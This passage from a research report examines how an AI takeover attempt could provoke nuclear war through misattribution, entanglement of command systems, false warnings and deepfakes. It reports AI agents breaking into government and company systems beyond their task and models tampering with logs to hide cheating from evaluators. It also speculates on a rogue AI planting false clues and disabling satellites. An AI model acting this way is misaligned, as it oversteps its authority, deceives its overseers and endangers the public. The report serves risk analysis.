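On 15 September, the agency that runs Medicare reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office found out several days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

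The twelve-week delay between the breach and the email is a poor guide to what would happen in a takeover attempt. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident in its records, when no victim was complaining, and another four to report it. A government whose power grid had failed would notice immediately and have its intelligence services investigate. The breach is more relevant as evidence that an agent can enter a government system and leave without the government knowing. If officials later discovered several such intrusions during a crisis, they might well mistake them for a rival's preparations for an attack.

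In some cases, nobody could identify the agents' owner. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI research organisation Transluce, found traces of agents probing sites belonging to the White House, the Department of War and other bodies, but no case in that data of an agent obtaining non-public information. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had behaved inappropriately on Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission sites. But according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were behind suspicious activity involving the Navy and the Justice Department. These were public websites, not systems that control weapons. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026)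 notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally.

Conditions were fairly easy here for identifying who was responsible. OpenAI searched its own records, compared evidence with Hugging Face and admitted responsibility, though slowly. Its agents were also not trying to hide from a state. According to the technical report, models sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to conceal cheating from the test's evaluator. That is worrying, but it is very different from trying to mislead a foreign intelligence service.

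An AI attempting a takeover might run on stolen computers, leaving investigators with no cooperative company to ask for logs. It might also plant false clues, as human hackers do. The Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea built their malware to look North Korean. We can only guess whether an AI would want states to blame each other. It would gain time if they did, but a nuclear war between them would set it back a great deal.

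Governments have sources that Hugging Face lacked. American intelligence might overhear Chinese leaders asking one another who was attacking them, which would be better evidence than anything in the malware. But this would help only if the leaders' communications were working and the Americans believed the conversation was not staged.

### Whether a rival would believe it

Investigators could identify the model that carried out an attack without learning who was behind it. In 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had manipulated its Claude model into attacking about 30 institutions around the world. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and Anthropic concluded "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese-sponsored group, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.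 If investigators traced an attack on a power station to Claude, they would have to consider whether a hostile state, a criminal or the US government had ordered it, or whether nobody had. After the 2025 case, many American officials would suspect China first.

RAND considered the problem only from Washington's point of view. But the agents that broke loose in 2026 came from American companies. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* mentions that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents, as has OpenAI. That record suggests that Beijing or Moscow is at least as likely to wrongly blame Washington as Washington is to wrongly blame them. Chinese investigators might correctly trace an attack to an American company's model running in an American data centre. They would also know that leading American AI companies have sold their services to the Pentagon.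 They might then conclude, wrongly but understandably, that the US government had ordered the attack.

Washington would say that it had lost control of the AI, but a guilty government would say the same, so Washington would need to offer proof. OpenAI and Hugging Face convinced each other because each independently held a copy of the same stolen credentials. The equivalent between states might be to let Chinese investigators examine the logs and servers of a leading American AI company when the Americans were most afraid of another attack. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI in place before a crisis. The two governments announced a similar channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a channel would let the Americans send evidence to China, but it would not give China a reason to trust that evidence.

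Two countries could still blame each other for an AI attack that damaged them both. Each government could point to its own blackouts and deaths as evidence of its innocence, but weapons sometimes hit the people who launched them. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, also infected companies in Russia, and the United States and Britain still blamed the Russian military for it the following February. If an attack was killing Americans and had killed a few Chinese people too, officials in Washington could conclude that China had launched it carelessly.

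A foreign government could accept that nobody ordered an attack by an AI and still hold the United States responsible for letting a company build the AI. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes two broadly compatible views of the Hugging Face breach. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue, because people had decided to switch off its safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thought that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI had carried out the hack by itself. A charge of negligence would be much less likely to lead to nuclear war than a charge of aggression, because a government that thinks its rival has been reckless may demand compensation but has no reason to expect a missile attack.

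### When declared policy allows a nuclear answer

The United States and Russia have both published policies that leave room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. New American administrations have usually set out their policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The Trump administration's 2018 review was unusually explicit, and the Biden administration replaced it in 2022 with a more restrained one. Russia revised its doctrine in a November 2024 decree on the basic principles of nuclear deterrence.

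| Policy | Non-nuclear attacks that could bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | "Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces, their command and control, or early warning |
| United States, 2022 | A narrow range of high-consequence attacks with strategic effects, in extreme circumstances |
| Russia, 2024 | Enemy action against state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation; conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity; a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that crosses the border |
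| China | None, since China promises never to use nuclear weapons first |

The 2018 definition does not name cyberattacks, but it classifies attacks by target, and a cyberattack can hit infrastructure. The attack in the RAND scenario struck water and power systems and killed 26 people. Whether that would count as "significant" is a political judgment, and the wording lets a president decide either way. The 2022 review said the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. But the Biden administration considered and rejected a promise never to use them first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

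Russia's conditions are more specific, and a takeover attempt could meet some of them by accident. An AI that blacked out Moscow would probably not meet them by that act alone, because the clause on threats to sovereignty refers to aggression with conventional weapons. An AI that disabled a command centre needed for nuclear retaliation could meet them if Russian leaders thought an enemy state had sent it. Less obviously, an AI could also meet the clause on mass launches, which includes drones. In the RAND scenario, an AI takes control of drones. If it sent a large number of them across the Russian border, Russian radars would detect the drones but not show that an AI was flying them. However, an AI might never control enough military drones to do this.

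Since deterrence has little hold on a rogue AI, these policies become relevant mainly when a government has already blamed another state.

These policies describe when a government might consider using nuclear weapons, but they don't require it to use them. They are deliberately vague so that an enemy can't calculate how much it can get away with. An American president could ignore a provocation that met every condition in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. By contrast, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but no outsider can enforce that promise, and some American analysts doubt that it would hold if a non-nuclear attack were destroying China's nuclear forces. The American and Russian documents both treat interference with nuclear command and control as especially grave, and an AI could interfere with it without knowing it had done so.

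### When nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly depend on the same satellites, radars and communications, so an attack aimed at one may cripple the other. He calls this danger entanglement.

American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles fired at American bases or ships and help missile defences intercept them. Some American communications satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy losing a conventional war would have a strong military reason to attack these satellites.

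Acton describes three ways the loss of such systems could lead to nuclear use. The victim may read the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, which he calls misinterpreted warning. It may also fear that it will soon be unable to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are fired, and decide to act while it still can. Finally, it may worry that its own nuclear weapons will not survive a first strike or that its orders will not reach them, and feel pressure to use them early. All three can be forms of inadvertent escalation.

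In a later article, *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton extends the argument to computer networks, where intentions are even harder to read. Technicians who find an intruder's code in a command network may not be able to tell quickly whether it is there to copy information or to shut the network down later, because spying and sabotage require much the same access. Malicious code can also spread beyond its intended target.

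Acton was writing about states. An AI's intrusion could be even harder to interpret, because its purpose might have nothing to do with what the victim fears. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and the agent in the Medicare portal was looking for health statistics. If a rogue AI entered a military communications network to get computing power or to hide a copy of itself, the operators would not guess why it was there. They would find an unknown intruder in a system that carries nuclear orders, during a week when civilian networks were collapsing.

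An AI attempting a takeover could also attack entangled systems deliberately. It would have reason to disable military communications satellites to stop governments from coordinating against it, and some of those satellites also serve nuclear forces. The AI might not know or care about their nuclear role. The victim would lose a nuclear communications link while unable to identify the attacker, and under its own doctrine the loss would be a grave matter.

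Some steps in this chain of events are doubtful. No 2026 incident is known to have involved a nuclear command system or a classified military network. Such networks are generally separate from the internet and far better guarded than a health statistics portal, though it is unknown how well they would resist a much more capable AI. Acton's scenarios mostly take place during a conventional war or an acute crisis between nuclear powers, when each side has reason to fear a nuclear strike. If a satellite failed while the United States and Russia were on ordinary terms, officials would have less reason to think a strike was coming. Entanglement is most dangerous if the AI attacks when two states are already close to war, or if they have spent the first week of the crisis accusing each other and moving their forces.

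### The record of restraint

States have responded mildly to cyberattacks so far. The Stuxnet program, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, destroyed around a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran did not respond with open military force. Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. NotPetya caused about 10 billion dollars of damage by a White House estimate, and the United States responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its government systems. The best-known violent response is Israel's 2019 bombing of a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

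In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of American military computers. Senior officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them. The misattribution did not lead to war because officials investigated before they acted.

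Ordinary people seem to share this caution. In a survey reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack with similar effects. A president who wanted to wait for better evidence might therefore face less public pressure to retaliate after a cyberattack than after a bombing.

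Australia's response to the Medicare breach fits the pattern. Albanese telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, set up a task force, and treated the breach as the company's failure, not as an act of the United States. But Australia is an American ally, OpenAI had admitted the breach, and the stolen information was aggregate health data. China would have had less reason to blame only the company if the same agent had breached one of its ministries.

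Past cases give good reason to think that a government would not immediately answer an unexplained cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they are a less reliable guide to what would happen next. The human attackers mostly kept the damage limited, perhaps because they feared retaliation, which might not deter an AI fighting for control. None of the attacks killed people on the scale of the RAND scenario or continued for weeks in several countries at once. The victims also had months to decide what to do, and nobody was threatening their ability to detect or answer a nuclear attack. Outside wargames, no nuclear-armed government has had to show restraint while its cities were without power, its warning systems were failing and its main suspect was another nuclear power.

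## Could a false warning lead a state to launch?

A government might also mistakenly believe that nuclear missiles were already on their way. Warning systems have shown attacks that were not happening, but in every known case, people realized the warning was false before anyone launched.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software that simulated an attack. Staff were testing it on a NORAD computer when it somehow got into the live display. A later briefing from the Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

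Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that four command posts saw the same picture, which matched the attack that officers had trained for. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board.

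NORAD needed eight minutes to judge with confidence that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive says that one radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning of a launch from a submarine close to the American coast, so such a missile could have landed by then. NORAD ruled out an attack largely because the radar crews saw no missiles. Wright adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. In a letter the following March, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), admitted that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

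At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says that within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screen showed nothing. The episode lasted about half an hour.

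Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers at all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes. They did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was replacing some zeros with 2s. The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

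Robert Gates, later defence secretary, told the best-known story from these alarms. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then a second reporting 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), revised after more documents came out, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems to fit the numbers better, since a chip that scattered 2s among zeros could easily have produced 2,200.

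Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Brown agreed that there were enough safeguards to prevent an attack based on false data, but told Carter that the situation was "very serious".

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker, judged the alarm to be false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently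 registered on the satellites as the flames of missile engines.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how Petrov's false alarm came at a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and experts disagree about what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig doubts it, because the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. If he is right, the popular claim that Petrov saved the world is too strong.

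On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. The Nuclear Museum says it was about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, and much bigger than their earlier rockets. Norway had sent a notice in December with a range of possible launch dates, but it never reached the Russian warning crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff each received a briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

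The tension lasted a few minutes, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. The rocket was flying north, away from Russia. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) finds that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates it three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger.

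The lost notice is relevant to a takeover attempt whichever of them is right, because a government about to fire missiles at an AI might warn its rivals first, and the warning might never reach the officers watching for incoming missiles.

### Why the safeguards worked

Officers could catch an error by checking satellite data against radar data. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four command posts both directly and through NORAD, so officers could also compare the direct data with what NORAD's computers were sending them.

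Conference calls gave people a chance to share their doubts. Duty officers at the command posts first held a missile display conference. If the possible threat remained, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

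In one of the four, on 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use his "remaining four or five minutes".

Separation between computer networks was a weaker safeguard at the time. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the separate test site that NORAD built afterwards. NORAD also changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports.

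The political scientist Scott Sagan has less confidence in the safeguards. He argues that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting deeper problems in their organisations. Brown worried that after repeated false alarms, people might ignore a real one.

### The same warning in a crisis

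A simple calculation shows why a political crisis would matter so much. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times likelier to appear if an attack is under way than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × 1,000

On a quiet day, a leader might put the chance of an attack at one in a million. The warning multiplies the odds by 1,000, which raises the chance to about 0.1 percent, so the alarm is almost certainly false. In a severe crisis, the same leader might start at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. The same warning raises those odds to 1,000 to 99, a chance of about 91 percent.

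| Chance of attack before the warning | After a warning 1,000 times likelier in an attack | After a warning 100 times likelier in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |

The figure of 1,000 may be too high for the American system of 1979 and 1980. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or one every 137 days, and none concerned a real attack. If an attack was certain to lead to a conference, a conference was about 137 times more likely on a day with an attack than on a day without one. Engineers have since improved the system, and its current rate of serious false alarms is not public.

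A takeover attempt could make a leader think a nuclear attack was much more likely, even before any warning appeared. Power stations would be failing, generals might blame a rival state, and the rival might be moving its forces. If the warning system then had the same fault as in 1980, the people looking at the screen would be much more likely to believe the false warning.

A crisis should also make leaders trust their warning systems less. If an AI was corrupting networks everywhere, false warnings would be more common, so any warning would be weaker evidence of an attack. A leader who understood this would use the figures in the right-hand column of the table, or even lower ones. But he might not know that the warning network was affected. Even if he thought an attack was 91 percent likely, he could still wait for it to land before deciding whether to retaliate.

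The historical evidence is mixed on whether tension makes people more likely to believe a false warning. Calm relations helped officers doubt the alarm of 1979, and the United States took a false report of a Soviet attack seriously during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But Petrov doubted his computer's warning in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War. None of these cases happened while civilian infrastructure was collapsing in both countries.

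One side's reaction to a false alarm can also alarm the other. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. During a takeover attempt, both countries might be handling false warnings within the same hour while seeing each other's bombers prepare to take off.

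### What a capable AI could weaken

Faking an attack would be harder for an AI than hiding evidence that there wasn't one. To fake an attack convincingly, it would have to make the same missiles appear at the right times on satellites and radars of different designs, some of which have separate links to the command posts. No public evidence suggests that any AI could do this, and an AI that wanted to avoid nuclear war would have no reason to try.

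Losing a radar by accident is easier to imagine. In the invented example, suppose a working radar would miss only one real attack in a thousand. If the satellites give a warning and the radar then detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 1,000, and the leader's estimate returns to the 1 percent where it began. If the radar has no power, or its data can't reach the command post, the estimate stays at 91 percent. The AI might have cut the connection for some unrelated reason. Officers would at least need to know that the radar was out of action, so that they did not take a blank screen as reassurance. According to the Nautilus Institute's analysis of an official instruction, Strategic Command has procedures for reporting such failures and using backups.

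The conferences also depend on communications. If officers cannot reach one another, they cannot find out that their screens disagree, and that disagreement was one of the best clues in 1980 that the warning was false. If they know that an AI can imitate voices, they may also distrust a colleague who calls to say that the radars show no missiles.

Human doubt is harder to assess. In June 1980 people noticed that the numbers were nonsense, but the data in November 1979 came from a realistic simulation. A deliberate deception would probably look more like the 1979 alarm, leaving officers to rely mainly on the radars and their sense of the political situation.

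Governments could themselves make people less likely to doubt a false warning by adding AI to their warning systems. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a blog post, points out that people usually cannot tell how an AI reached its conclusion, so they can't be certain that it is correct. In 1980, an officer who saw the raw numbers could tell that they were wrong, but might have missed the error if given only an AI's confident summary.

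### Deepfakes and the Pakistani minister's reply

Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) warns that deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) could persuade a leader that a nuclear first strike had begun. It cites a 2022 fake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce a full mobilisation. Neither involved a nuclear warning. The article recommends that humans keep control of early warning.

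Even a crude fake can get a reaction from a minister in a nuclear-armed state. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was false. The fake was only a written article, and a quick check with the Israelis would have exposed it.

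Asif's tweet is good evidence that a senior official can believe a fabricated threat and answer it in public, but much weaker evidence that a fake could cause a launch. As far as is known, he did not order nuclear forces to do anything, and a leader considering a launch would normally hear from a warning system and his military commanders, not from social media. A fake would be more dangerous if it circulated shortly before a false warning. A video of a rival's generals discussing a first strike might raise a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and a false alarm from a faulty satellite an hour later could then convince him that an attack was under way.

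### The return of catalytic nuclear war

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, retells the Pakistani case in an article for the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy. He uses it to argue that people should take catalytic nuclear war seriously again. During the Cold War, the main fear of this kind was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many people considered it unlikely.

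There were good reasons to think that a plan to trick the superpowers into nuclear war wouldn't work. Johnson mentions that a terrorist group was unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. A small state that already had one would still have needed to make its attack look like a superpower's, and a single explosion looks little like the start of an all-out war. Both superpowers also had submarines that would survive a first strike, so they had time to find out who was responsible. If they did, the state behind the attack could expect to be destroyed.

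Johnson argues that digital technology could let a third party provoke a nuclear war without having a nuclear weapon. It could interfere with warning systems, or flood a country with false information during a crisis. In one of his fictional scenarios, an attacker deceives two states at once, and each believes the other is responsible. In another, false satellite images appear to show one country moving its mobile missile launchers, and its rival attacks first. He admits that interfering with early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but expects AI to make it easier.

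Johnson's scenarios show how a catalytic war could start without a third party using a nuclear weapon, but not how likely that is. In each, a government has to believe the deception and attack before it makes the checks that stopped every earlier false alarm. Johnson notes that a state might uncover the fake, or that its rival might reassure it through a private channel.

A rogue AI could be more likely than Johnson's attacker to set off a catalytic war, because it would not need to wait for a crisis. A takeover attempt would create one, and fear of retaliation might not restrain the AI. But unlike Johnson's attacker, a rogue AI would usually have reason to avoid a war. It might still cause one unintentionally if it spread false information to keep governments divided and misjudged how frightened they would become.

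### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, although Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. If contact with the leadership was lost, nuclear weapons were exploding and other conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

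Little is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in a newspaper interview that it still existed and was on duty. In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Outsiders cannot check either statement, and neither shows how the system now works, whether officers must still approve a launch, or whether anyone has added AI to it.

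A takeover attempt could cut Russia's leaders off from their forces, which would meet one of the reported conditions for a launch through the Soviet-built Perimeter system. Another reported condition is nuclear explosions, which the attempt would not itself cause. A government would cause them if it attacked the AI with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, although it is not clear whether Perimeter would register explosions high above the ground. A mistaken launch would require several failures at once, and the officers in the bunker would then have to misread the situation.

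Perimeter might make a false warning less dangerous. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it relieved the pressure on leaders to launch quickly. A leader who trusts that his country can retaliate after his death has less reason to fire before he is sure the attack is real.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics mainly argue that an AI could not reach the systems that launch nuclear weapons, and that leaders would wait for confirmation before ordering a launch.

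Launch systems are generally separate from the internet, and some are very old. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries launch orders, and officers saw its age and isolation as protection. Johnson warns that nuclear systems described as closed may still be open to interference. But he cites no case in which an intruder came close to launching a weapon, and there is none on the public record. An AI sending a launch order by itself is therefore one of the less plausible ways for a nuclear war to start.

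Isolation does little to help a leader who has bad information. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) takes a similar position. It argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgment. It sees a greater danger that AI will lead people to misjudge a situation, and says that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

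Past false alarms support the claim that people wait for confirmation. Officers waited in 1979 and 1980, and so did Brzezinski, who thought he had half an hour to live. Leaders also know that their submarines would survive a first strike, so they could still retaliate if they waited. A launch on a false warning is therefore unlikely, even in a bad crisis.

But leaders may have little time to wait. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and says that missiles able to manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to under 10 minutes. Waiting also helps only if better information can arrive, and a takeover attempt might have disabled the radars and telephones that would supply it.

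## What do simulated crises show about the pressure to escalate?

The officers who dismissed past false alarms had working radars and little reason to suspect that anyone had hacked their networks. No known case shows what leaders would do if they thought an intruder was inside their nuclear command system during a crisis. Researchers have studied this with wargames, in which people, or more recently AI models, make decisions in an invented crisis.

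### Teams with a hacked command system

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

Some teams had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command and control. It would probably work, and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Other teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. The remaining teams faced both situations or neither.

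Nearly all the teams planned responses to two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control there. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, but 9 percent, or roughly ten teams, did in the second.

| Team's position in the second crisis | Attacked the neighbour's nuclear command by computer | Used nuclear weapons |
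|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit, and its own system was safe | 82% | 21% |
| Had an exploit, and its own system was vulnerable | 92% | 11% |
| Had no exploit | Just over 30% | 0% |

The last row includes teams whose own system was vulnerable and teams whose system was safe. The researchers had told all the teams that they had no access to the neighbour's network, but almost a third included such an attack in their plans.

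The games gave little support to Acton's warning, in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, that a state might use its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. No team cited fear of being hacked in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no exploit, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some said this was because they weren't sure their weapons would work.

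Having an exploit made teams bolder. Many players thought hacking was less provocative than an air strike because it was covert and the victim might not be able to prove who had done it. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and about half of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

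If an AI broke into a country's nuclear command system, that country's leaders would be in much the same position as the vulnerable teams, and the games suggest that most leaders in that position would become more cautious. A rival's reaction might be more dangerous. If it learned that the system was down, it might see a brief chance to destroy the country's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. Nobody has tested this, but the players' enthusiasm for attacking nuclear command systems makes it plausible.

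Many of the vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams did this. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. An AI attempting a takeover could trigger such an order by breaking into the network, even if no state had attacked.

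The games are an imperfect guide to a real crisis, partly because the researchers deliberately made the exploit very powerful. They say one like it is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Schneider, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), argues that centralised command systems can give states a reason to escalate deliberately, while complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make inadvertent escalation more likely. The effects of a rogue AI would therefore depend on each country's command system.

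The teams also had no live opponent and wrote a plan for each crisis without ever seeing how the neighbour responded. The neighbour had an exploit but did not use it during the game, so the players were reacting to the fear of losing control of their weapons, not to an actual loss. They also always knew which country was threatening them.

### Answering a cyberattack with force

In their survey, Kreps and Schneider also found that people were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force, which suggests that people care about the type of weapon as well as the damage it does. Schneider and colleagues report that case studies, experiments and earlier wargames have found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

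*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* concludes from decades of research that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation. But the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, the kind of crisis that matters most here. Surveys of the public are also weak evidence of how a president would react if his generals told him that his early-warning network had failed.

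If people hesitate to retaliate after a cyberattack because they associate hacking with stolen files and broken websites, they may hesitate less during a takeover attempt, which might soon involve hijacked drones and vehicles killing people in the streets. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises faced this kind of attack and regarded it as an act of war if China was behind it.

### AI models as decision-makers

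Governments may turn to AI for advice when a crisis moves too fast for their staff. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) says that American national security organisations have already begun using large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers are also building versions to help senior officials plan for crises and choose between responses.

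*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of AI models. In each simulation, a single model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, it could choose from 27 kinds of action, including negotiations, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

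Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations. All five escalated in some way, and most did so even from a peaceful start. The models tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers caution that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

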